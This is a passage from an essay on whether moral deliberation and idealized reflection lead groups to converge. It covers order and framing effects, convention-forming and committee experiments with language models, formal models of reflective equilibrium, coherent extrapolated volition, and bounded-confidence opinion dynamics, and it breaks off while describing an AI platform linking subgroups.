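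The researchers told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases or said they already had a stable opinion. The typical time for the first case was only 98 seconds, so the result is weak evidence about what a weekend of discussion would do. But it suggests that a brief pause to reflect, which is easy to build into an AI tool, is not enough to remove the effect of order.

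The wording of a case had a larger effect. When 800 people are expected to die, a programme that saves 200 for certain is the same as one under which 600 die for certain. In problems of this kind, 79 per cent of philosophers preferred a gamble to the certain option when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32 per cent did when they were described as lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. Two groups given the same facts in these two wordings could begin their discussion with opposite majorities.

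The evidence that order also changes the principles people hold is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. The doctrine holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the larger study the figures were 59 and 62 per cent respectively, so the effect did not recur. The shift in judgments about cases is better supported, and a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reports that later research has confirmed it.

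The effect of order on parallel groups depends on how an organizer arranges the cases. The one-point shift on Switch equals 0.62 standard deviations, so individual ratings had a variance of about 2.6, and the averages of random groups of ten would have a variance of about 0.26. If half the groups considered Switch first and half second, order would add 0.25 (half a point, squared), nearly doubling the variance between groups. Using the same order for every group removes that extra variance, but it shifts all the groups in the same direction, so their agreement partly reflects the order. Giving each member a random order avoids both problems, because the effects mostly cancel within a group. An organizer who uses a chatbot as an adviser has less control, because each conversation may raise the considerations in a different order.

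These calculations assume that discussion does not change group averages. Participants in the experiments judged alone. A group that compared the two cases might notice the inconsistency and correct it, or might settle on whichever judgment its members had made first.

### Isolated populations of language models

The same design works with language models. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. In each round, two copies each chose a letter without communicating, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last five rounds. The instructions didn't mention a wider population, but whole populations still settled on one letter.

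The researchers then limited the choice to Q and M and ran 40 separate populations of each of four models. Copies without any history chose the two letters about equally often. If chance alone decided the outcome, about half the populations should have settled on each letter.

| Model | Populations that settled on M | Populations that settled on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 0 |
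| Llama 2 | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 |

Only the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is compatible with an even chance. In the Llama models, a preference for M appeared once the copies had some history. For example, a Llama 3.1 copy that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85 per cent of the time. After the mirror image of that history, failing with Q and then with M, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Asymmetries like this added up until every population reached the same result.

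Testing a model on its own would not have revealed this bias. The letters are equivalent and the copies had no preference at first, yet the agreement of forty Llama 3 populations could be mistaken for strong evidence that M is the better choice. The bias also depended on the labels. When Llama 3 populations had to choose between F and J, they split 24 to 16.

A single population can also remain divided. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each could play with only three others, and ran the game 432 times. More letters survived in tightly clustered networks than in well-mixed ones, and more survived when copies remembered ten rounds than when they remembered two. With the longer memory, clustered networks settled after 190 rounds, compared with 615 for well-mixed ones. However, the clustered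 networks often settled on several letters at once, so fast agreement among neighbours was a poor sign of overall agreement.

Neither experiment involved moral views or people, and the models are old. Letters are also a special case, because the only reason to choose one is that others have chosen it. A person who thinks assisted dying is wrong has reasons that don't depend on what others say.

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five AI agents discuss 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds each and choose among three options. In one set of tests, the researchers ran the models on their own hardware and removed all randomness, so that repeating a discussion gave exactly the same text. They then made harmless changes to the scenario, such as rephrasing a sentence or altering the layout, and compared 20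 versions. The committees' positions diverged over the rounds, and they often reached different decisions. When the agents judged once, without discussion, the decision usually depended less on the wording.

In another set of tests, the researchers repeated identical discussions on commercial services, with the setting for randomness at zero. The committees still diverged. The distance between the average preferences of two committees grew roughly as follows:

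distance after t rounds = starting distance × e^(λt)

The table gives the estimates of λ for one scenario. The last column converts them into growth between rounds 3 and 20.

| Committee | λ | Distance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.022 | 1.5 |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 |
| Several models, no assigned roles | 0.095 | 5.0 |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 |

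Committees with a high growth rate may still have ended close together, since they may have started almost identical. But an organizer who uses several models to avoid a shared slant may get less repeatable results. Limiting the agents' memory to the last three arguments instead of 15 slowed the growth in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it, which suggests that the agents were amplifying small differences by returning to earlier arguments. An AI mediator that revised its draft after every comment might amplify small differences in the same way.

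### Reflective equilibrium as a procedure

People might undo the effects of order and chance by reviewing their judgments and removing inconsistencies. The philosopher John Rawls called it reflective equilibrium when a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together after each has been adjusted to the other. If people reached the same equilibrium wherever they started, path dependence would only be temporary.

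Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned this idea into a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). An agent in the model starts with a list of sentences and a fixed set of arguments that determine which sentences follow from which. It accepts some of the sentences, rejects others and may leave the rest open. These initial commitments can conflict. The agent also needs a theory, a consistent set of sentences that serve as its principles.

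The score for a theory and a set of commitments has three parts:

score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's consequences match the current commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness is higher when the current commitments stay close to the initial ones. It stops the agent from reaching a neat theory by abandoning everything it used to believe. The researcher chooses the weights a, s and f.

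The agent then works in turns:

1. It keeps its commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the best combination of account and systematicity.
2. It keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments with the best combination of account and faithfulness.
3. It repeats both steps and stops when a full round changes neither the theory nor the commitments.

In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used a model of this kind to test whether agents with different initial commitments come to agree. The agents did not all reach the same equilibrium, but the process increased agreement among them. Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. Every agent in their model finds an equilibrium of its own, but it was surprisingly hard to get a community to settle on a small number of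 equilibria.

Some of the difference may come from how researchers represent beliefs. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents as simple classifiers, which sort cases into categories, while Lohse's simulations use formal logic. It also notes that the belief spaces in all these models are highly simplified. The models relate to moral reasoning because philosophers proposed reflective equilibrium as a method for ethics, but their results describe artificial agents, not the moral views of actual people.

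### One case apart at the start, three at the end

An example much simpler than any of these models shows how two coherent end points can arise. Ana and Ben each judge three cases, Switch, Drop and Push. Both accept Switch and reject Push, but Ana accepts Drop and Ben rejects it. The cause of their disagreement could be as trivial as the order in which they read the cases.

They consider three theories and score each one by the number of their judgments it matches, minus 1.5 points for every principle it contains.

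| Theory | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the most lives is always acceptable | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Killing one person to save others is always wrong | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Redirecting a danger is acceptable; using someone's death as a means is wrong | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

Ana adopts the first theory, which conflicts with her judgment about Push. Changing that judgment gains one point for the better match and loses, say, half a point for departing from where she started, so she changes it and now accepts all three acts. Ben adopts the theory that killing is always wrong and gives up his judgment about Switch, so he now rejects all three. Scoring the theories again changes nothing for either of them, so they stop, now disagreeing about all three cases instead of one.

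Neither Ana nor Ben has made a mistake under the procedure's rules. Each ends with a score of 1 after the penalty for changed judgments. Ana would score only 0.5 with Ben's view because she would have to change two judgments to reach it, and Ben would score only 0.5 with hers for the same reason.

The result depends on the settings. If the penalty for each principle is 0.5 points instead of 1.5, Ben prefers the two-principle theory, which fits all his judgments as they are. He and Ana then end up disagreeing on two cases. If the penalty for changing a judgment is more than a point, neither of them changes any, so they still disagree on one case. With the original penalty for principles, however, each is left with a theory that conflicts with one of their judgments.

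Three cases with two possible verdicts each allow eight sets of starting judgments. Under the original settings, four of the eight lead to Ana's end point and four to Ben's. If all eight are equally common, reflection raises the chance that two people give the same verdict on every case from one in eight to one in two. But two people disagree on an average of 1.5 cases both before and after reflection. A researcher would therefore report a large increase in agreement if they counted identical positions, but none if they measured the average number of disagreements.

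More cases and arguments could break the tie between the two camps, though philosophers have long disputed whether they would do so for people who reflected under ideal conditions. Talking to each other might also help Ana and Ben agree, but starting points matter there too. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) reports a simulation in which agents with conflicting interests exchanged arguments. Agents who tactfully avoided disagreement reached consensus more often if they began with an accurate idea of their own interests, while agents who argued for their favourite option reached it more often if they began with a mistaken idea.

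Another way to weaken the influence of the starting point is to let the procedure change its answers at random. Qiu and colleagues describe such a method for language models. It picks a question, draws a new answer that takes account of the current answers to all the other questions, and repeats. Because the draws are random, the method can move on from a set of answers where Ana or Ben would have stopped, so in the long run it favours highly coherent sets of answers wherever it began. But Ana's and Ben's final views are equally coherent. A random procedure would spend time at both, so two groups using it could still report opposite verdicts if they stopped at different moments.

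## Whether ideal reflection would end in agreement

Ana and Ben settled on opposite positions after considering only three cases and three theories. With full information, sound reasoning and unlimited time, one of them might have found an argument for changing sides. If such ideal reflection would lead everyone to agree, groups that still disagree after a well-run process have not finished reflecting. Otherwise, more time and better information might leave their disagreement unchanged or widen it.

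### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Universal convergence is the claim that all reasoners, whatever they value at first, would reach the same moral views after ideal reflection. Local convergence is the weaker claim that people who start with similar values would. A separate claim is that there is a single correct idealization, meaning one right way to specify ideal reflection, including how much weight to give intuitions and which arguments to consider first.

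Universal convergence implies local convergence, but not the reverse. A single correct idealization implies neither, since one procedure could lead different people to different conclusions. People might also agree under every procedure even if no procedure is the correct one. Suppose that reflection starting from general principles would lead both Ana and Ben to accept Drop, while reflection starting from vivid cases would lead both to reject it. If each used a different procedure, they would disagree, and neither could show that the other had reflected wrongly.

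Convergence can also be more or less specific. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, David Sobel (1999) points out that two people might both want to listen to music, or, more specifically, to hear the same Rolling Stones album very loud. Perhaps all rational beings want to live a good life, but such general agreement would not settle any moral question.

### The case for convergence

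The argument for universal convergence has roughly these steps:

1. Much moral disagreement comes from false beliefs, missing information or bad reasoning.
2. Ideal reflection removes all of these.
3. Where disagreement remains, the arguments favour one answer, whatever a person's starting point.
4. People who reason well for long enough will find those arguments and change their views to match.
5. Ideal reflection therefore ends in agreement.

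The claims about error are modest. Two people may disagree about assisted dying only because they expect different effects on disabled patients. Better information can even change what people want for its own sake. In *Converging on values* (1999), the philosopher Donald Hubin gives the example of someone who loves dangerous sports, learns that this frightens their family, and tries to lose the desire. But the conclusion that ideal reflection would end in agreement also requires that the arguments favour one answer for everyone.

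Michael Smith defended the claim that ideal reflection would end in agreement in *The Moral Problem* (1994). For Smith, people have a reason to do something if fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do it. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, have every relevant true belief and deliberate correctly, which includes looking for a systematic justification of their desires, much as in reflective equilibrium. Hubin describes a case that suits this account, in which two people want their friends to flourish but do not care about strangers. When they try to make their desires fit together, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, so both come to want everyone to flourish.

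Smith expected all rational beings to converge in this way, partly because moral argument has so often brought people to agree in the past. Convergence would not require everyone to have the same tastes. People with different tastes can agree about what anyone should do in given circumstances, if the circumstances include the person's tastes. Smith prefers beer to wine, for example, but accepts that he would have a reason to visit a good wine bar if he preferred wine.

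Jürgen Habermas tests moral norms by discussion rather than private reasoning. In his view, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion without coercion, where nobody is excluded, anyone may question any claim and only the better argument counts. No real discussion meets these conditions, but Habermas thinks that people who argue in earnest presuppose them. He applies the test to norms that regulate everyone's interests, and does not expect universal agreement about what makes a life good, because that depends on a person's history and community. Assisted dying involves both kinds of question, so someone who accepts his view could still expect some disagreement about it to last.

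Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that three leading moral theories disagree less than they seem to. One is based on principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, another on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the third on principles that would make things go best if everyone followed them. Parfit claimed that the best versions of these theories support the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. However, he revised the theories, so people who held the original versions may not accept the combined one. The combined theory also leaves out the view that each act should be judged by its own results. Agreement among theories is also different from agreement among people, although Parfit expected people to agree too if they knew the facts, understood the arguments and were free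 from distorting influences.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on people's idealized wishes. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that agree. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a better-informed Fred would ask for box B.

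The proposal allows for failure. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for an extrapolation that could plausibly end in several different ways, and "muddle" for resulting wishes that contradict each other, as when Fred would want a banana only if he did not have one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent, so agreement would not be a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky had doubts about building in these weighting rules even before publishing them. If the extrapolation turned out too chaotic, the AI was to stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

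Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, makes the same allowance. If nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes rule out an AI that turns people into paperclips but differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclip outcome and leave the toppings alone. If people's extrapolated wishes did not agree about anything, the designers should suspect that they had specified the extrapolation badly. This is reasonable engineering advice, but it makes the claim that people would converge hard to refute, because designers could keep changing the procedure until it produced agreement. Arbital warns against making a dozen attempts, on the grounds that the version that finally passed would probably just have better-hidden flaws.

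Arbital also suggests that people can agree on a procedure even when they disagree about its likely result. Two scientists with different estimates of an electron's mass could both accept an AI that weighs the evidence by shared rules. This form of meta-consensus should be easiest to reach before anyone has seen the answer. The comparison is imperfect because an electron's mass doesn't depend on what the scientists think, while people's extrapolated wishes may have no common answer.

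A contributor to the forum discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* objects that coherence and extrapolation work against each other, because agreement becomes harder the further the AI extrapolates. The contributor would first find what people already agree on and extrapolate from there. Yudkowsky's remedy is to have people grow up together in the extrapolation. That may well bring them closer, but their agreement would then partly reflect their influence on one another.

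### The case against

Bernard Williams argued that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. Deliberation can correct a false belief, find a better means to an end, bring an option vividly to mind or work out what would make for an entertaining evening, but it has to start from existing motives. Williams's example is a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. Other people can call him cruel, but if nothing in his motives would lead him to change after sound deliberation, then on Williams's view he has no reason to change. People who start with different motives may therefore deliberate perfectly and still want different things.

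Smith accepted much of this account and relied on the search for coherence to lead people to agree. Hubin doubts that it can. Someone might like strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. Liking all berries and no citrus fruit would be tidier, but it is hard to say what is mistaken about the original tastes. In a more serious case, two people may begin with slightly different views on income tax, but as they learn more and reason better, one comes to favour radical equality and the other hardly any redistribution. Something similar happened to Ana and Ben. Hubin adds that even two people with identical desires might systematize them in different, equally good ways.

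Sobel argues that the convergence Smith needs is very demanding, even after allowing for tastes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, whom Sobel quotes, has a taste against spinach, because he would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he does not want to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Full convergence would require people to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and to share all their ideals, including personal ones that nobody thinks morality requires, such as always dressing fashionably. Smith could reply that agreement about right and wrong would be enough, which is also all that groups deliberating about a law would need.

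In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street considers a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer, and who is perfectly consistent and well-informed, so he has no errors whose correction would change his aim. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people, given what he values. But she argues that he would have to be very unlike any human being, since people have many attachments that conflict with such an aim. His case is therefore a problem for universal convergence but not for local convergence.

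Defenders of universal convergence can reply that Caligula has missed the fact that suffering is bad. If that is a truth like any other, he is not fully informed. But defenders must then explain how he could discover it. Defining ideal reasoners as caring about suffering would make their convergence on that point trivial. Without that definition, defenders need an argument that would persuade someone who begins with no concern for others, and none has won general acceptance.

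John Rawls gave reasons to doubt even local convergence. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that free and reasonable people will go on disagreeing because evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague, and a person's life experience affects how they weigh competing values. Idealization would reduce some of these obstacles, since someone who knew everything would have no trouble with complex evidence. It is less clear that unlimited time to reflect would make a nurse and a judge weigh mercy against fairness in the same way. But Rawls thought that people with different moral outlooks could support the same political principles, each for their own reasons, much as the Pragmatists and Optimists both wanted to keep the Bloomfield Track.

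### Rival ways to idealize

These arguments mostly start from a given procedure for reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks which procedure to use if what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her would see the change as brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would call it insight. Full information seems to include the novel, but if there are no independent facts about value, nothing else can show which description is right.

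Carlsmith considers several ways to choose among reflection procedures and finds a problem with each. Full information does not settle how to balance simple principles against intuitions, though it might seem neutral. People could follow their current preferences about how to reflect, but those preferences may conflict, and this approach would leave no way to criticize them. Asking what an idealized person would prefer is circular. That standard is also too easy to meet, because brainwashing can produce someone who approves of the brainwashing.

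A person might also be unable to understand an idealized version of themselves. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a fully informed descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines. Present-day Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, and he cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

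In reply, Carlsmith suggests that many different procedures might lead to similar conclusions, in which case it matters less which one is correct. Even if they do not, hardly any plausible idealized version of him would devote itself to torturing cats or eating bricks. Idealizations that disagree about the best future could still agree on what to avoid, which fits Yudkowsky's view that preventing something should require less agreement. This seems the most defensible kind of convergence, but it would leave many questions open for groups that must choose between two laws when neither is monstrous.

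### What MacAskill and Moorhouse think must converge

The fullest recent treatment is Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), in which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether humanity will achieve most of the value that the future could hold. They argued in an earlier essay that only a narrow range of futures would meet that standard. Reaching one of these futures through moral agreement would require convergence that is widespread (including most people with power), accurate (people agree on the right view) and motivational (people want to promote what is good, even if it turns out to be something other than the causes they now support).

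People already agree about a good deal, but MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this weak evidence that ideal reflection would end in agreement. Almost everyone values health and wealth, which are useful for nearly any purpose. People may stop agreeing once technology lets them pursue their ultimate aims directly, since a life designed for the most intense pleasure could look very different from one designed to satisfy a person's preferences. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

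MacAskill and Moorhouse are also cautious about the moral progress of recent centuries. People judge the past by modern values, so history will naturally seem to have moved in the right direction. Much of the improvement came because mistreated groups demanded it, which farmed chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do. Values may not even be converging. The notes to the version on the Effective Altruism Forum cite research by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce and euthanasia. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they have not vetted the paper.

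Superintelligent advisers could correct many errors and help people reflect much more. But people might not want advice that threatens their identity or interests. Politicians already tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and to ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. People who chose AI advisers in the same way could reflect for a very long time without moving any closer to agreement.

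Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The alternative MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on is subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on a person's own preferences, perhaps after idealization. They think each view makes one part of convergence easier and another harder.

| | Would people reach the same view? | Would they act on it? |
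|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | More likely, because there is a truth to discover | Less likely, because the truth may be far from what people want |
| Subjectivism | Unlikely, because people start with different preferences and reflect in different ways | More likely, because each person's view comes from their own preferences |

Under moral realism, how people respond to moral truths depends a good deal on how moral belief relates to motivation. If believing that an act is wrong automatically makes people less willing to do it, they may avoid learning uncomfortable truths. If it does not, they may learn the truth without changing their behavior, like someone who accepts a duty to give to charity but never gives.

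Under subjectivism, the main obstacle to agreement is what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "free parameters", questions that neither facts nor logic will settle. Two people could both become utilitarians who want as much pleasure as possible and still disagree about what pleasure is, which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. People can also reflect in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to their first intuitions.

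Two people who have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions have only a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all of them (0.9^20). MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that a few remaining disagreements could eliminate most of the future's value. But for groups discussing whether to permit assisted dying, agreeing on 18 points out of 20 would be a remarkable success. MacAskill and Moorhouse's pessimism therefore does not apply directly to ordinary moral questions, where success requires much less agreement.

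MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three possibilities. Almost no one might converge, humans might converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, or all of them might broadly converge. Many people find the second most natural, since humans have so much in common. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it has become less plausible, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead people to a very precise view. Strong arguments or the nature of experience might do so, but these should also influence beings who are not human. Some readers replied that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a six-year-old's certainty about staying best friends with a classmate forever, because both people may change beyond recognition.

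They place more hope in partial convergence followed by a deal. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill imagines environmentalists who keep the Earth and utilitarians who settle distant galaxies. Each side gets most of what it wants without changing its mind. Such deals become harder when both sides want the same resources. A group could also extort concessions by threatening to do things others find terrible.

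### One end point, several or none

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. In the notes, they model reflection as a random walk, in which a view shifts in many small, random steps. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection moves a view about 10 times as far. Two people who start with the same view typically end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as from where they started.

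This model has no end point. A simple addition gives it one:

new view = old view + k × (end point − old view) + random step

If k is 0, nothing pulls views in any direction, and they drift apart without limit. If k is 0.1, each step takes a view a tenth of the way to the end point before a random step moves it again. The table shows the standard deviation of people's views on a single scale, assuming everyone starts at the same place and the random steps have a standard deviation of 1.

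| Steps of reflection | No end point (k = 0) | One end point (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.3 |

If reflection has one end point, people reach it wherever they start, which is universal convergence apart from some remaining noise. If it has several, where people end up depends on which side of a boundary they start. Suppose that views on a scale from 0 to 10 move to 2 or 8, whichever is nearer. People who start at 4.9 and 5.1 end 6 points apart, while people who start at 0 and 4.9 end together. Local convergence then holds for most pairs of similar people but fails for those on either side of a boundary. Simulations of reflective equilibrium have produced several end points. Yudkowsky left open whether different starting definitions of extrapolated volition would settle in different places or all lead to essentially the same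 one.

### What agreement would show about moral truth

Even if ideal reflection led everyone to the same conclusion, that conclusion might not be true. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Enoch. An ideal judge of the time is someone whose judgment matches the actual time, but the time does not depend on the judge. If moral truth is like this, agreement among ideal reasoners is at best evidence of it. For Smith and Habermas, by contrast, ideal agreement is part of what makes a moral claim correct. In their view, inferring correctness from ideal agreement takes little further argument, but real groups never meet the ideal conditions.

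For a realist, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely people would be to agree anyway:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if people can detect a moral truth ÷ chance of agreement if they cannot)

Suppose, for illustration, that humans would agree on some principle 90 per cent of the time if they could detect its truth and 80 per cent of the time if they could not. Their agreement would then multiply the odds that they can detect it by about 1.1. If the figures for beings with unrelated origins were 90 and 10 per cent, their agreement would multiply the corresponding odds by 9. For the same reason, agreement among groups that share an AI model is weaker evidence than agreement among groups that do not.

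Humans could agree for several reasons unrelated to moral truth. Hubin mentions that they begin with similar desires and may be naturally inclined to seek consensus. Street argues that natural selection would have led people to value things like caring for their children whether or not any independent moral truth supported this. Realists can reply that evolution also gave humans a general ability to reason, which they have used to discover mathematical truths that were of no use to their ancestors. The comparison is encouraging for realists, but mathematicians can check a proof step by step, while moral philosophers have no equally accepted test.

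Lasting disagreement would not prove that there is no moral truth, since some reasoners might be unable to recognize it. Such disagreement would still be a problem for Parfit, who accepted that deep conflict under ideal conditions would make it hard to believe that people can recognize moral truths. It would be a bigger problem for Smith, who held that without convergence nobody would have any normative reasons. Sobel objects that if desires did not converge, people would still have reasons, though different ones. For example, a preference for chocolate ice cream gives someone a reason to choose it even though other rational people prefer vanilla.

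### What an hour or a weekend can show

The experiments on deliberation tested people with ordinary knowledge and limited time, so they provide little evidence about ideal reflection. In the random-walk model, the standard deviation after three steps is 1.7 without an end point and 1.6 with one, a difference that few studies could detect. After 100 steps, it is 10 without an end point and 2.3 with one. Nobody knows how many steps a weekend of deliberation represents, but a weekend is a tiny part of the reflection that philosophers have in mind.

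Early agreement or disagreement could also be misleading. Two groups' views might converge over a weekend because a briefing corrects their factual errors, then diverge over the following years as they work out what their different values imply. Or their views might diverge at first because each group hears different arguments, then converge once both have heard them all.

Experiments can do more to test the claim that much disagreement comes from factual error. Researchers could ask members of opposing groups to judge assisted dying under the same stated assumptions, for instance that no one would feel pressure to die because of a new law. If the groups then agreed, their dispute would be mostly about facts. If they still disagreed, better information about that risk would be unlikely to end the dispute.

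Researchers could also follow the same people through months of repeated reflection, with separate groups and a control group that only answers the questionnaires. If the spread of opinion kept growing roughly in proportion to the square root of time, the results would resemble a random walk. If it levelled off, something would probably be keeping people's views from moving further apart, though this could be a sound argument, a shared upbringing or reluctance to keep changing their minds.

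## What happens when groups compare their results

Groups that deliberate separately usually come into contact eventually. A government that commissions several forums needs a single policy, and an organizer may want each group to hear arguments that only the others thought of. This contact can bring their conclusions closer together, but if groups have influenced one another or share an AI model, their agreement counts as fewer independent results.

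### Groups that listen only to those nearby

In a bounded-confidence model, each group takes seriously only the positions that are fairly close to its own. The best-known version, by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, repeats one step for all groups at once:

new position = average of all positions within the tolerance, including the group's own

The tolerance is the largest distance at which one group listens to another. Suppose five groups rate a policy at 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 and then see one another's ratings. With a tolerance of 1.5, the groups at 1 and 2 move to 1.5, the groups at 8 and 9 move to 8.5, and the group at 5 stays where it is because no other group is close enough. No group moves after that. The five positions have become three, but the between-group spread has fallen only from 10 to 9.8.

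With a tolerance of 3, all five groups end at 5:

| Round | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 5 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The middle group never moves, but the other four could not agree without it. It is just close enough to the groups at 2 and 8 to draw them toward the middle, and they bring the groups at 1 and 9 with them. Without the middle group, the lower pair would settle at 1.5 and the upper pair at 8.5. Navajas and colleagues saw confident moderates play a similar role in their groups of three.

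*On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) notes that positions in this model always settle after a finite number of rounds, in clusters that lie further apart than the tolerance. A higher tolerance usually means fewer clusters, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2016), but *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions a case, found by Hegselmann, in which a slightly higher tolerance turns a consensus into five clusters. *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (2026) shows that positions may never settle if some groups are more tolerant than others.

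The model describes how groups come to agree, regardless of whether their answer is good. If 9 were the right rating, contact with other groups would have moved the group that started there away from it. A group that refuses to move can also draw another group toward its rating without offering any argument. Suppose one group stays at 2 whatever happens, while another starts at 5 with a tolerance of 3. The second group halves the distance in every round and ends up close to 2.

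Organizers may be able to choose how stubborn their AI delegates are. In *Belief Engine* (2026), pairs of AI debaters argued opposite sides of ten topics. On compulsory voting, the distance between their positions shrank by 1.31 points when both were set to be open and by 0.36 when both were set to be stubborn. The topic also mattered, and two open debaters moved only 0.52 points closer on whether homeopathy does more harm than good.

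### Averaging the answers of separate groups

An organizer can combine groups' results without the groups having any contact. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event eight factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions, and afterwards everyone answered all eight again alone. The average of four group answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. Answering again without discussion reduced the error by less than 3 per cent.

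Discussion made people's answers more similar within each group but less similar between groups. In this case, the answers improved as the groups diverged. Members of the same group tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging answers from people in different groups gave 26 per cent less error than averaging answers from the same number of people in fewer groups.

Averaging groups' answers works when their errors partly cancel out, but nobody can check whether this happens on a moral question. The average may also be a position nobody would defend. If one group would permit assisted dying for anyone who suffers unbearably and another would ban it, there is no reason to think the best law lies halfway between them. Averaging is safer for the factual parts of a dispute, such as how many patients would ask for assisted dying each year.

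Contact can also improve estimates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites 2019 research by Becker and colleagues in which social influence made crowds more accurate and less polarized despite their members' political biases. This research also concerns accuracy, so it supports exchanging factual estimates more than exchanging moral verdicts.

### AI that carries arguments between groups

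AI systems can connect many small conversations when a group is too large to hold a single one. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) tested a platform called Thinkscape on groups of about 35 people. It divided them into seven subgroups of five, each with its own AI agent. Each agent picked out important points from its subgroup's text chat and passed them to the agents in other subgroups, which raised them in their own chats.

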